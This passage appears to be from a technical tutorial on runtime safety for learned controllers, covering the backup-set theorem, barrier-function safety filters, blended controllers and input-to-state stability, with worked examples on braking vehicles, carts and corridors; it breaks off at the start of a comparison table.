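Backup controllers often do not drive the system strictly inward from the boundary of the recoverable set. Under full braking, the margin d − v²/10 stays constant, so a vehicle that starts on the boundary moves along it until it stops at the wall. The same happens wherever the backup only just succeeds from the states on the boundary. In these cases, continuity alone is not enough to prove invariance.

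### The backup-set theorem

When a plant's recoverable set has no formula, the backup-set theorem defines the set by predicting what the backup controller would do from the current state. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a modified F-16. It starts from a constraint set h(x) ≥ 0 and a locally Lipschitz backup controller k_b. The method also needs a backup set h_b(x) ≥ 0, a smaller region inside the constraint set that k_b keeps forward invariant. For a quadrotor that must stay inside a box, for example, the paper uses the states inside the box with speed below a small limit.

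A small invariant set is much easier to find than the whole recoverable set. Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) note in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* that a region V ≤ c around an equilibrium, where V is a quadratic Lyapunov function, often works. Using only this region would make the controller very cautious, so the method adds every state from which the backup controller can safely reach the original region within a fixed time T.

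Let φ(θ, x) be the state that the plant reaches after θ seconds under k_b, starting from x. The safety margin is

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ(θ, x)) }.

The first term indicates whether the plant would end in the backup set if the backup took over now. The second measures how close the plant would come to violating a constraint before then. The recoverable set consists of the states with h_I(x) ≥ 0. For the braking vehicle, with h = d and T long enough for it to stop, the second term is the distance left when it stops, d − v²/10.

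The argument has four steps:

1. The plant and k_b are locally Lipschitz, so there is exactly one backup trajectory from each state, and φ(θ, x) is locally Lipschitz in x. Nearby starts stay near each other over the horizon.
2. The functions h and h_b are locally Lipschitz. Applying them to φ and taking the minimum preserves this property, so h_I is locally Lipschitz as well.
3. Since h_I is continuous, any state with h_I > 0 has only states with h_I > 0 close around it, so it can't be on the boundary of the recoverable set. The boundary therefore lies where h_I = 0, and a trajectory can't leave the set unless the margin first falls to zero.
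4. If the backup runs for a while from a recoverable state, the rest of its trajectory is the remainder of the one that passed the check. That remainder satisfies the constraints, enters the backup set and stays there. The new state is therefore recoverable too, so k_b keeps the recoverable set forward invariant.

The third step connects the backup to the learned controller. The blending theorem relies on this step when it gives the backup full control where h_I = 0. Its proof also requires the combined law to be continuous, because a discontinuous law could apply the backup only on the boundary, as in the second counterexample.

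The second step doesn't use derivatives, so the theorem also covers constraint functions with corners, such as the smaller of an altitude margin and the distance to a fence. Van Wijk and colleagues make the stronger assumption that k_b is continuously differentiable. Their filter uses the derivative of φ with respect to the starting state, a derivative that Singletary and colleagues avoid computing.

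### When the backup law jumps

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with exits at x = −3 m and x = 3 m and a hole in the floor between x = −1.5 m and x = −0.5 m. The backup law drives the robot to the nearer exit, right if x ≥ 0 and left if x < 0, and stops it there. Let h = |x + 1| − 0.5, the distance to the hole, and assume the exit zones are large enough that the first term of h_I has no effect.

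From x = 0.01, the robot goes right and stays at least 0.51 m from the hole. From x = −0.01, it goes left and drives into the hole, where h falls to −0.5. The margin h_I therefore jumps from about +0.5 to −0.5 at x = 0.

The first step of the theorem fails because two starts 2 cm apart lead to exits 6 m apart. At x = 0, Filippov's definition allows trajectories in both directions. The second step depends on the first, and h_I is discontinuous here. The third step fails because the recoverable set ends at x = 0, where the margin is half a metre instead of zero. The fourth step still holds for every start between x = 0 and the right-hand exit, excluding x = 0, because the backup brings the robot to safety from there.

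An engineer could therefore verify this backup law correctly on the right-hand side of the corridor and still build an unsafe hybrid controller with it. If the backup takes over only as h_I approaches zero, a learned controller can drive left across x = 0 with an apparent margin of half a metre. Once the robot crosses, the backup would drive it into the hole. A one-period check with a correctly computed recoverable set would prevent this, because the check does not depend on the size of the margin.

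Backup manoeuvres often require a choice between left and right. In Singletary and colleagues' work, the aircraft backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to whichever side makes the turn shorter. If such a law chose the side from the current heading at every instant, its command would jump where both turns are equally long. With a single straight fence ahead and the wings level, both turns come equally close to the fence, so the margin need not jump with the command. An obstacle on one side would remove that symmetry, and the margin could then jump too.

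### What a state error costs

Lipschitz continuity also puts a number on how near "nearby starts" stay. Let δ be the distance between two trajectories of the same closed loop. Their velocities differ by at most Lδ, so the distance grows no faster than a debt at a compound interest rate of L. This gives the Grönwall bound,

δ(T) ≤ e^(LT) δ(0).

The monitor needs this bound because it predicts the backup trajectory from a measured state, whereas the plant starts from the true one. If L = 1/s and the measurement is off by 0.1 m, the error can grow to at most 0.74 m over 2 s and 14.8 m over 5 s. If h is a distance, the true margin could be smaller than the predicted one by the same amount, so with a 5 s horizon the monitor would have to keep almost 15 m in reserve.

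Van Wijk and colleagues build this reserve into the recoverable set. They surround the predicted trajectory with an envelope wide enough to contain the true one, and prove that the plant is safe if the envelope is. They also have to account for errors that keep entering throughout the manoeuvre, because the backup law acts on the estimated state.

The Grönwall bound is a worst case and can be far too pessimistic. While the braking vehicle is moving, its equations are dd/dt = −v and dv/dt = −5, which also have L = 1/s. It takes 4 s to stop from 20 m/s, so the bound allows a 0.1 m/s error in the measured speed to grow into a distance error of 5.5 m. The formula for braking distance gives an error of 0.4 m. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) warns that margins based on this bound can become conservative for long horizons, and lists closed-loop properties, such as linearity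 and contraction, that allow tighter margins.

### Why contraction removes the growth

A Lipschitz constant limits how much two velocities can differ, but it doesn't determine whether the difference drives the trajectories apart or together. For example, dx/dt = x and dx/dt = −x both have L = 1/s, but over 5 s a gap of 0.1 m grows to 14.8 m under the first equation and shrinks to 0.7 mm under the second.

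A one-sided Lipschitz constant c keeps this information. It satisfies

(x − y)·(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ c|x − y|²

for all x and y, and it gives the bound δ(T) ≤ e^(cT) δ(0). Unlike L, it can be negative. In that case the closed loop is contracting, which means that the distance between any two trajectories shrinks exponentially, and an error in the initial state matters less the further ahead the monitor looks.

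Contraction also limits the effect of a persistent disturbance. Suppose wind adds up to 0.1 m/s to the plant's velocity. If only L = 1/s is known, the predicted and true positions could be 14.7 m apart after 5 s. If the closed loop contracts at a rate of 1/s, they are never more than 0.1 m apart, because at that distance the law reduces the error at least as fast as the wind can increase it. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes how, with contraction, the bound on this error for backup trajectories settles to a nearly constant value as the horizon grows. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that the bound can shrink during operation as the controller's estimate of the disturbance improves.

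A longer horizon enlarges the recoverable set, because the backup has time to reach its small invariant set from more states. But if the reserve grows exponentially with the horizon, it eventually cancels that gain. A backup law that makes all trajectories converge, for example by returning a drone to a fixed hover point, avoids this trade-off.

### Invariance without continuity

Continuity is sufficient for these proofs but not necessary. Full braking, for example, is discontinuous at standstill. If the brakes always oppose the motion, the acceleration is −5 m/s² for positive speeds and +5 m/s² for negative ones. This jump has no Lipschitz constant, but it drives neighbouring speeds together, so the one-sided bound still holds. Mestres and colleagues note that a condition of this kind suffices to make Filippov trajectories unique. The corridor law jumps in the opposite direction, from −1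 to +1, and drives neighbouring states apart.

Projected dynamical systems are a larger class of discontinuous systems that stay in a set. They follow a given velocity H(x) inside the set, and at the boundary they remove the part of H(x) that points outward. With the safe set x ≤ 0 and H = +1, the cart moves at 1 m/s until it reaches 0, then stays there. Mestres and colleagues explain that when the set is convex, one can show that it is forward invariant and that each starting point has a unique trajectory. A trajectory here is a curve that satisfies the equation at almost every moment. Researchers use these systems to model power networks and traffic flows, for example.

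For x < 0, this example has the same velocity as the second counterexample, but the projected system has no states outside the set, as if a buffer stopped the cart at the edge. In the counterexample, the cart can cross the edge, and the control law then drives it further away. Commanding zero speed at exactly x = 0, and +1 on both sides, would not fix this, because the Filippov trajectory would still cross. Projected systems therefore justify discontinuous laws where something enforces the boundary exactly, such as a mechanical stop or a step in a computer program. They offer less support for a controller that acts on a measured position.

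A more practical alternative is to extend the safety condition slightly beyond the safe set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) derives forward invariance from the barrier inequality dh/dt ≥ −α(h) in one line, by applying Nagumo's theorem at the boundary, but this proof requires locally Lipschitz dynamics. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a modern version that doesn't use Nagumo's theorem and needs only continuity, but requires the inequality to hold on an open region containing the safe set. Just outside the set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h has to rise. A trajectory therefore can't leave the set, because it would have to pass through states where h is negative and falling, which the inequality rules out.

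The square-root law fails this test. With h = −x, the inequality requires h to rise just outside the set, but under this law h falls there at the rate √x. We can fix this by changing the law only outside the set, so that u = √|x| for x ≤ 0 and u = −x for x > 0. The new law is continuous, and t²/4 is no longer a solution, although its slope still grows without bound as the cart approaches 0 from inside.

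Ong and colleagues' lemma does not cover this repaired law, because it requires α to be locally Lipschitz and the cart approaches the edge too quickly for any such α. Konda and colleagues' more general theorem does cover it, because it allows α to be arbitrarily steep on the inside. A related result in Nagumo's 1942 paper requires a Lipschitz-type bound only between each state outside the set and the nearest state in it. *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions* (2019) similarly relaxes the Lipschitz requirement for systems that combine continuous motion with jumps.

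Extending the inequality also helps the plant recover from disturbances. Xu and colleagues prove that, for locally Lipschitz systems, the function that equals zero in the safe set and −h outside it is then a Lyapunov function, so a plant that a disturbance has pushed out of the set returns towards it. The repaired law also brings the cart back towards the set, from 10 cm past the edge to 1.4 cm past it in two seconds. Under a small persistent disturbance, the plant may stay outside the original set, but it converges to a slightly larger one.

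For discontinuous laws, Mestres and colleagues give a condition of the same type. No Filippov trajectory leaves the set if h does not decrease under any of the Filippov velocities at states just outside it. The second counterexample fails this condition because the velocity outside is +1. It would meet the condition if the verified law applied at every x ≥ 0 instead of only at 0. The cart would then drive up to the edge and stay there, because the command is +1 on one side and −1 on the other. A real controller with a period of 0.1 s would switch back and forth between these commands, which is called chattering, and the cart could go almost 10 cm past the edge each time.

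## When are safety filters and blended controllers continuous?

Safety filters and blended controllers are meant to avoid chattering by changing the command gradually as the state approaches the edge of the safe set. Both can act at every instant, so continuous-time invariance proofs apply to them if the combined control law meets the proofs' continuity conditions. A continuous backup law does not by itself ensure that the combined law meets those conditions.

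### The barrier-function filter

The usual filter is for plants in which the command enters linearly,

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f(x) is the motion without any command, and g(x) describes how strongly each input acts. By the chain rule, the barrier function h changes at the rate

dh/dt = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u,

where L_f h = ∇h·f is the change that happens without a command and L_g h = ∇h·g is the effect of each input on h. The barrier inequality dh/dt ≥ −α(h) is therefore a linear inequality in u. At every state, the filter looks for the command closest to the learned command k_d(x) that satisfies it:

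minimise ½|u − k_d(x)|² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. With only one constraint, it has a simple formula as its solution. Let

ψ = L_f h + L_g h k_d + α(h)

be the slack that the learned command leaves in the inequality. If ψ ≥ 0, the command is acceptable and the filter passes it on. If ψ < 0, the shortest way to an acceptable command is to move in the direction of L_g h. A step of c times L_g h raises the slack by c|L_g h|², so the filter needs c = −ψ/|L_g h|². Both cases fit into one line:

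u = k_d + max(0, −ψ) L_g hᵀ / |L_g h|².

Xu and colleagues derive this formula for a learned command of zero, and measuring u relative to k_d gives the general version. They also prove that the filter is locally Lipschitz wherever L_g h ≠ 0. They prove this by checking that each operation in the formula preserves the property. Sums and products of locally Lipschitz functions are locally Lipschitz, and taking max(0, ·) never increases the difference between two values. Division by |L_g h|² also preserves the property where the divisor is not zero. The functions f, g, ∇h and α must themselves be locally Lipschitz, and so must k_d, because the filter reproduces any jump in a learned command that it accepts.

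The verified part of the filter is h, and the formula contains no backup law, so the filter's continuity depends on the smoothness of h instead of the continuity of a backup law. But if designers compute h by predicting the backup trajectory, ∇h depends on derivatives of the backup law.

For the braking vehicle, h = d − v²/10 and u is the acceleration, which gives L_f h = −v and L_g h = −v/5. If α(h) is simply αh, with a constant α, the inequality becomes

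u ≤ −5 + 5αh/v.

Suppose v = 20 m/s, α = 10/s and the learned controller always commands full acceleration. The filter first intervenes 44 m from the wall. At 42 m it makes the vehicle coast, at 41 m it brakes at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 m it brakes fully. The Simplex monitor with a period of 0.1 s intervened at almost the same distance, 44.05 m, but its command went straight from +5 to −5 m/s². The distances are similar because α = 10/s keeps h from falling at a rate that would bring it to zero in less than 0.1 s.

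This filter never commands more than 5 m/s² of braking inside the safe set, because h already accounts for the limits of the brakes. In general, though, the program may have no solution that the hardware can deliver, a case that the theorem of Xu and colleagues excludes by assuming unlimited inputs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives this risk as one reason for preferring a Simplex design, and its own design has several backup controllers. The paper adds that if the command does not enter the plant linearly, the filter may have to solve a non-convex problem, for which it is difficult to guarantee an answer in time.

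### Where the input has no effect on the barrier

When the vehicle is at rest, L_g h = 0, because a change in acceleration has no immediate effect on the margin. This is harmless ten metres from the wall. The slack there is positive, so the limit on u rises above the motor's maximum as v approaches zero, and the filter makes no correction.

The filter is discontinuous at the wall. If a vehicle approaches with h = 0, the acceleration limit is −5 m/s² at every positive speed. At standstill, with d = 0 and v = 0, the inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0, and the filter passes any learned command, including full acceleration into the wall.

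The formula shows what can go wrong. When the filter intervenes, its correction has size −ψ/|L_g h|, so a vanishing L_g h can make the command jump or grow without limit. Mestres and colleagues give an example of each:

- **A jump:** the learned command is always 2 and the constraint is xu ≤ 0. The filter outputs 2 for x ≤ 0 and 0 for x > 0.
- **Unbounded growth:** the filter looks for the smallest u that satisfies a(x) + 2x₂³u ≤ 0, where a(x) = 2x₁x₂ + x₂²(1 − x₁² − x₂²). At x₁ = 1, it outputs about −100 for x₂ = 0.1 and about −10,000 for x₂ = 0.01, but 0 for x₂ = 0.

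In all three examples, the problem occurs at a state where Slater's condition fails, meaning that no command satisfies every constraint with strict inequality. For a single linear constraint, the condition holds if L_g h ≠ 0. It also holds if L_g h = 0 and L_f h + α(h) > 0, and then no correction is needed near that state.

### Several constraints at once

A filter may have to avoid several obstacles, or combine a barrier inequality with a Lyapunov condition. Mestres and colleagues classify the resulting controllers by the conditions that the constraints satisfy at a given state. The table applies when a best command exists, the cost is strictly convex in u, the constraints are convex in u, and both the cost and the constraints are twice continuously differentiable. An active constraint is one that the chosen command satisfies with equality, and its gradient measures how it changes with each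 input.

| Condition on the constraints | Controller | Trajectories from each start |
|---|---|---|
| The gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent | Locally Lipschitz | Exactly one |
| Slater's condition holds, and every subset of these gradients keeps the same rank nearby | Locally Lipschitz | Exactly one |
| Slater's condition holds, with a single input and linear constraints | Locally Lipschitz | Exactly one |
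| Only Slater's condition holds | Continuous, but possibly not locally Lipschitz | At least one |
| Slater's condition fails, but commands of limited size satisfy the constraints at all nearby states | Bounded, but possibly discontinuous | At least one in Filippov's sense |
| None of these holds | Possibly discontinuous and unbounded | Possibly none |

The results on trajectories hold for at least a short time from each initial state. For linear constraints, designers can test Slater's condition at any state by solving a linear program, without first computing the filter's command. They can therefore find the regions where the command might jump and keep the plant away from them.

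The fourth row requires at least two active constraints. If a single linear constraint is active and Slater's condition holds, its gradient cannot be zero, so the first row applies. The standard example for the fourth row is due to the mathematician Stephen Robinson and has four constraints. At each state (x₁, x₂), the controller chooses the smallest command (u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄) that satisfies

- u₃ − u₂ ≥ 1
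- u₃ + u₂ ≥ 1
- u₃ − u₁ ≥ 1
- u₃ + u₁ + x₁u₄ ≥ 1 + x₂.

Slater's condition holds everywhere, because a large enough u₃ strictly satisfies all four constraints. At x₂ = 0, the smallest command is (0, 0, 1, 0). For 0 < x₂ ≤ x₁²/2, the smallest command keeps the first three inputs at those values and sets u₄ = x₂/x₁ to satisfy the last constraint. For larger x₂, the other inputs change as well.

Now compare the states (s, 0) and (s, s²/2) for a small positive s. They are s²/2 apart. The fourth input is 0 at the first state and s/2 at the second, so the slope between them is

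(s/2) / (s²/2) = 1/s.

The slope is 10 at s = 0.1 and 100 at s = 0.01. No Lipschitz constant works near the origin, although the command is continuous there. The condition in the second row of the table fails because the last constraint depends on u₄ only when x₁ ≠ 0, so the four gradients have rank 3 at x₁ = 0 and rank 4 on either side.

The continuous law in the previous section under which a trajectory left the safe set is based on this controller. The plant in that example moves with dx₁/dt = ½ and dx₂/dt = u₄, and its two trajectories from the origin follow these same two curves.

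Mestres and colleagues point out that Robinson's result seems to contradict a textbook theorem that such solutions are Lipschitz. But the textbook uses "Lipschitz" for a weaker property, which they call point-Lipschitz continuity. It compares the command at one fixed state with the commands at nearby states, but not the commands at two nearby states with each other. Robinson's controller has this property at the origin. The property guarantees a unique trajectory if the plant is at rest at the fixed state or has only one state variable, but not in general.

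A continuous filter whose trajectories are not unique can still be safe if it enforces the barrier inequality slightly beyond the safe set, as in the previous section. The program must then have a solution throughout that larger region.

The same approach covers a learned law with jumps, provided its commands stay bounded and L_g h ≠ 0 near the edge of the safe set. The filter makes every velocity satisfy the barrier inequality, whatever the network outputs. Filippov's construction averages nearby velocities, and because the inequality is linear in the velocity, the averages satisfy it too, so no Filippov trajectory can leave the safe set. The learned law therefore needs to be Lipschitz for unique trajectories and smooth commands, but not for safety.

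### Chattering and how to smooth a filter

Jäger and colleagues also object that small fluctuations near the edge can switch the safety constraint on and off repeatedly, causing chattering and wearing out the actuators. In the formula, though, switching the constraint on does not in itself cause a jump, because the correction is zero when ψ reaches zero. A measurement error changes the command by at most the error times the local Lipschitz constant.

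For the braking vehicle, the limit on u changes by 5α/v for every metre of distance. With α = 10/s, a 1 cm error in distance changes the limit by 0.025 m/s² at 20 m/s, but by 0.5 m/s² at 1 m/s and by 5 m/s² at 0.1 m/s. The objection is serious for a slow vehicle close to the wall, where L_g h is almost zero. Reducing α to 1/s makes these changes ten times smaller, but at 20 m/s the filter then begins to limit full acceleration 80 m from the wall instead of 44 m.

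Steering around an obstacle leads to a similar problem. Suppose a vehicle moves at constant speed and b is its squared distance from the centre of a round obstacle, minus the squared radius. Steering changes the heading first, so it has no immediate effect on db/dt. Designers therefore apply the barrier inequality to ψ₁ = db/dt + k₁b instead, where k₁ is a positive constant. If ψ₁ stays nonnegative, so does b. The steering command does affect dψ₁/dt, except when the vehicle is heading straight towards the centre or straight away from it. Close to a head-on course, the required steering can be very large, and its sign depends on which side of that course the vehicle is on.

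Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, address such abrupt changes by putting a low-pass filter between the program and the plant. The plant receives a smoothed command u_f, which follows the program's output ν according to

du_f/dt = (ν − u_f)/τ.

Smoothing a safe command afterwards could make it unsafe, because the plant would receive the correction too late. Liu and colleagues avoid this by treating u_f as part of the state. The original safety inequality, which used to restrict the command, now restricts the combined state (x, u_f). They apply the barrier inequality once more, so that ν keeps the combined state in the permitted region. The limits on the command become barrier functions as well, which gives

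−κ(u_f − u_min) ≤ du_f/dt ≤ κ(u_max − u_f)

for a chosen constant κ. With limits of ±5 and κ = 1/s, the command can never change by more than 10 units per second.

A simulation compared this method with a standard filter and with a filter that penalised changes between successive commands. Each steered a vehicle around a round obstacle. The new method gave the smoothest commands. The penalty hardly helped, and from one starting direction, 15 degrees off a head-on course, it led to a point where the optimisation program had no solution. There were no hardware tests.

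The guarantee limits how quickly the command changes over time, which protects the plant from abrupt commands. It does not cover how the command varies from state to state. The proof assumes that some Lipschitz ν satisfies all the constraints at once. But ν is the solution of a quadratic program with several constraints, so the conditions in the table apply to it. Whether trajectories are unique must now be settled for the larger system.

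Another approach is to choose the constraints so that the filter is smooth from the start. In *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions*, Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler (2024) design filters for plants with polynomial dynamics. They require the constraints to be regular in order to obtain a unique Lipschitz command and prevent chattering. At a corner of the safe set, regularity means that a single direction leads inward from all the boundaries that meet there.

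Their filter also does not alter the existing controller's commands in a region around its normal operating point, and it brings the plant back to that region in finite time if it leaves. A wider zone between this region and the edge of the safe set lets the filter act more smoothly, but leaves a smaller region in which the existing controller works undisturbed. They demonstrated the method in simulations of a power converter.

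### The blended law

A blended controller doesn't solve an optimisation problem. It averages the learned command k_d and the backup command k_b, using a weight λ that depends on the margin h_I from the backup-set theorem:

u = (1 − λ(h_I)) k_d + λ(h_I) k_b.

Singletary and colleagues give the backup a weight of λ = e^(−β max{0, h_I}), with a positive constant β. This weight is 1 at the edge of the recoverable set, one half at h_I = ln 2/β and about 5% at h_I = 3/β. If the hardware has a fixed range for each input, a weighted average of two feasible commands is also feasible, so blending avoids the problem of a filter that has no solution.

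Their theorem states that the recoverable set is forward invariant under the blended law. The proof has four steps:

1. The functions h_I, λ, k_b and k_d are locally Lipschitz, so the blended law is locally Lipschitz too. Each state has exactly one trajectory.
2. On the boundary of the recoverable set, h_I = 0 and λ = 1. The blended command there equals the backup command.
3. The backup keeps the recoverable set forward invariant. By Nagumo's theorem, the velocity under the backup therefore points inward or along the edge at every boundary point. The blended law produces the same velocity there.
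4. Nagumo's theorem also works in the other direction, so the set is forward invariant under the blended law.

The first step relies on the backup's continuity both directly and through h_I, and the second relies on it through h_I. The learned controller's continuity matters only in the first step, and Simplex doesn't require it. Many networks are continuous, since linear layers with the usual activation functions give a Lipschitz function, though it may be very steep. But a network that chooses between separate manoeuvres, such as turning left or right, is not continuous.

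However, the theorem allows k_d to depend on time as well as state, and to jump in time. This allows for a human pilot, whose commands are not a fixed function of the aircraft's state. It also helps with a discontinuous network, because a computer typically evaluates the network at fixed intervals and holds the output in between.

Suppose the network computes its command k_d from the state at the start of each period, and the computer holds k_d constant for 0.1 s. A constant is Lipschitz in the state whatever network produced it, so the theorem guarantees that the plant stays in the recoverable set until the period ends. The next period then starts from a state in the set, and the same argument applies with the new constant. Holding the output therefore removes the continuity requirement on the network, as long as the weight and the backup command are still updated with the state throughout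 the period.

A more direct argument works for the weight that Singletary and colleagues use, which is 1 both on the edge of the recoverable set and outside it. If a trajectory left the set, it would follow the backup law alone from its last moment inside. But the backup law is locally Lipschitz, so only one trajectory starts from that point, and it stays in the set. This argument assumes nothing about the network except that the blended system has a trajectory. The safety of the set therefore does not depend on the requirement on the learned controller, which only ensures that trajectories exist and are unique.

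### Filtering and blending on the same cart

The difference between the two methods is easiest to see with the cart dx/dt = u and the safe set x ≤ 0. Let h = −x be the distance to the edge, and suppose the learned controller always drives towards the edge at 1 m/s. The barrier inequality with α(h) = αh allows speeds up to αh, so the filter gives

u = min(1, αh).

With α = 2/s, the cart drives at full speed until it is 50 cm from the edge. Its speed then falls in proportion to the remaining distance. About two seconds later it is 1 cm from the edge, and it never crosses it.

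For the blended controller, suppose that the backup drives away from the edge at 1 m/s and that h_I = h. The law is

u = (1 − λ) − λ = 1 − 2e^(−βh).

The two commands cancel at h = ln 2/β, so the cart stops there, although neither controller would stop it there by itself. With β = 2/m, this point is 35 cm from the edge. The cart moves towards it from both sides, because the learned command has more weight further from the edge and the backup has more weight closer to it.

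This stop is safe, but it can interfere with the task. Suppose the task is to park the cart 20 cm from the edge, and the learned controller does this by commanding the speed 2(h − 0.2). The filter with α = 2/s never intervenes, because this speed is always below 2h, so the cart parks at 20 cm. The blended controller with β = 2/m parks it about 50 cm from the edge. Increasing β to 20/m reduces the error to less than 1 cm, because the backup then has little weight at 20 cm.

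Steeper laws are less suitable for digital control, whether they come from a filter or a blend. If a computer updates the entire command every 0.1 s, the filter for the cart is safe for α up to 10/s. With α = 15/s, a cart 5 cm from the edge would be told to move at 0.75 m/s and would be 2.5 cm past the edge by the next update. A blended controller with β = 100/m would command almost full speed at the same distance and overshoot by about 5 cm. Both laws are Lipschitz, but the invariance proofs assume that the command follows the state without delay.

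Jäger and colleagues object that blending can create unintended resting points, that conflicting commands can cancel, that it is difficult to design a weight for which one can prove both safety and stability, and that the weight may have to bring in the backup earlier than necessary. The cart example shows the first two problems and, with β = 2/m, the last. The objection about proofs is more convincing for stability than for safety. The invariance theorem depends only on what happens at the edge, where the backup acts alone, so one can show that the plant stays in the set without analysing the mixture. But where the plant comes to rest depends on the mixture, and can't be determined from proofs about the two separate controllers.

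The cart's behavior also depends on the backup. If the backup stops the cart instead of reversing it, the blended law becomes u = 1 − e^(−βh). This is positive everywhere inside the set and close to βh near the edge, so the cart approaches the edge much as it does with the filter. The resting point at 35 cm disappears because the backup no longer opposes the learned command.

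## How does continuity protect stability against noise and learned corrections?

A blended controller can keep a cart safe but still bring it to rest in the wrong place. In bounded correction, a network adds a limited term to the backup command, and in imitation, a network copies the backup law. Both methods keep the classical command as the reference everywhere, so the backup law's convergence proof still holds in a weaker form. The plant receives a command that differs from the backup's by a bounded amount, and the proof has to show how far this difference can move the plant from its target.

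### One inequality for three kinds of error

Suppose the backup law k has a Lyapunov function V. Without errors,

dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x, k(x)) ≤ −W(x),

where W is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. In practice the sensors report x + e instead of x, so the plant receives the command k(x + e). Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, gives a short argument for why a small error does little harm if k is continuous. In that case k(x + e) is close to k(x), so dV/dt is close to its intended negative value and V still falls. The argument breaks down only near the target, where W is so small that even a slight change can outweigh it. The state therefore approaches the target and then stays near it.

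Learned corrections and copying errors enter in the same place. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of k, and let n be a network that copies k to within ε. Its command at the measured state differs from k(x) by at most

|n(x + e) − k(x + e)| + |k(x + e) − k(x)| ≤ ε + L|e|.

If a second network adds a correction of at most ρ, the total command error Δ is at most L|e| + ε + ρ. Let G be the most that one unit of command error can add to dV/dt. Then

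dV/dt ≤ −W(x) + GΔ.

Only the backup law has to be continuous here. The inequality depends on the size of the correction and how closely the copy matches k, not on how steep either network is. A correction that jumps between −ρ and ρ satisfies the same bound if the closed loop still has trajectories, which it does when a computer holds each correction for a fixed time.

The plant dx/dt = x + u shows the sizes involved. Without control it drifts away from x = 0, but the law u = −3x turns it into dx/dt = −2x. With V = x², a command error of at most Δ gives

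dV/dt ≤ −4x² + 2|x|Δ,

which is negative whenever |x| > Δ/2. A learned correction of at most 0.4 therefore leaves the state within 0.2 of the target. A sensor error of at most 0.1 changes the command by up to 0.3 and leaves the state within 0.15. A copy that is accurate to 0.05 leaves it within 0.025. If all three errors occur together, the bounds add up to 0.375.

### Choosing the limit on a correction

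Engineers also call bounded correction "residual control" because the network supplies only what the classical law leaves out. Suppose an unmodelled load adds 0.3 to dx/dt. Under u = −3x alone, the state settles at 0.15. A network that learns to add −0.3 brings it back to zero, but only if the limit ρ is at least 0.3. A larger limit lets the network correct more, but it also lets a badly trained network push the state further from zero. With ρ = 0.4, such a network could push in the same direction as the load and hold the state at 0.35.

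The limit on the correction can also shrink near the target. If the program clips the correction to at most |x|, the closed loop lies between dx/dt = −3x and dx/dt = −x, so the state converges to zero whatever the network outputs. Sontag describes a more general result: an asymptotically stable system stays so under any disturbance that is small enough relative to the state. But such a correction vanishes at the target, so it can no longer cancel a constant load.

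### Input-to-state stability

For large corrections, designers need a property that also covers states far from the target. A closed loop dx/dt = f(x, k(x) + d) is input-to-state stable if every trajectory satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup |d|).

The term β describes how the starting state's influence fades to zero over time. The increasing function γ, with γ(0) = 0, converts the largest disturbance into a distance from the target. In the example above, the bound is |x(t)| ≤ e^(−2t)|x(0)| + ½ sup |d|. Without a disturbance, the definition reduces to asymptotic stability from every starting state.

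If the closed loop is linear, asymptotic stability already implies input-to-state stability. Sontag shows that this fails for nonlinear plants, using dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)u. The smooth law u = −2x/(x² + 1) cancels the nonlinear factor and gives dx/dt = −x. With a correction d, the closed loop becomes

dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d.

Under a constant correction of 0.4, the state settles at 0.5 if it starts below 2 but grows to infinity in finite time if it starts above 2. Under a constant correction of 1, it grows to infinity in finite time from any starting point, taking about 2.4 seconds from x = 0. The state can grow without limit even when the correction fades to zero, as it does with d = 1/√(2t + 2) and a starting state of √2.

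Subtracting x from the control law solves the problem. The closed loop is then dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d, and the cubic term dominates when x is large. With a constant correction of 0.4, x now converges to about 0.20 from every starting state, and with a correction of 1 it converges to about 0.57. The original and modified laws are both smooth and stabilise the undisturbed plant, so these two properties are not enough to justify adding a network's output. A designer has to establish input-to-state stability, or at least a bound for the corrections and starting states that will occur. Sontag reports that input-to-state stability is equivalent to the existence of a smooth function V with dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + γ(|d|), where α and γ are increasing functions. This has the same form as the inequality for command errors.

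### A discontinuous law that tolerates errors

Suppose the plant dx/dt = x + u has the backup law u = −2 sgn(x), which commands −2 for positive x and +2 for negative x. For 0 < x < 2, the state moves towards zero at speed 2 − x, and from x = 1 it arrives after 0.69 s. For x > 2, the command is too weak to overcome the plant's drift.

The continuity argument does not apply to this law, because near zero even a tiny sensor error can change the command from −2 to +2. Even so, a sensor error of at most 0.1 can give the command the wrong sign only while |x| ≤ 0.1. Outside that range the law always pushes the state back, so the state ends up within 0.1 of the target, closer than under u = −3x. A learned correction of at most 0.4 has no lasting effect if the state starts within 1.6 of zero, because the backup command is always strong enough to overcome it.

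Sontag explains this with a second argument, which relies on the smoothness of V. The command k(x + e) would make V fall if the plant were at x + e. The true state x is close by, and if ∇V and f are continuous, they have almost the same values at both points. The command therefore makes V fall at x as well, except very close to the target. This argument does not require k to be continuous. Sontag also reports a theorem that some feedback law, possibly a discontinuous one, can withstand small sensor and actuator errors exactly when the plant has a continuously differentiable control-Lyapunov function. A control-Lyapunov function is one that some command can reduce at every state other than the target, and some tasks have no continuously differentiable one.

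The table compares the sign law with linear laws of different steepness. The entries for the sign law assume continuous control and a start within 1.6 of zero.

| Backup law | Final distance, correction up to 0.4 | Final distance, sensor error up to 0.1 | Largest change in command from that sensor error |
|---|---|---|---|
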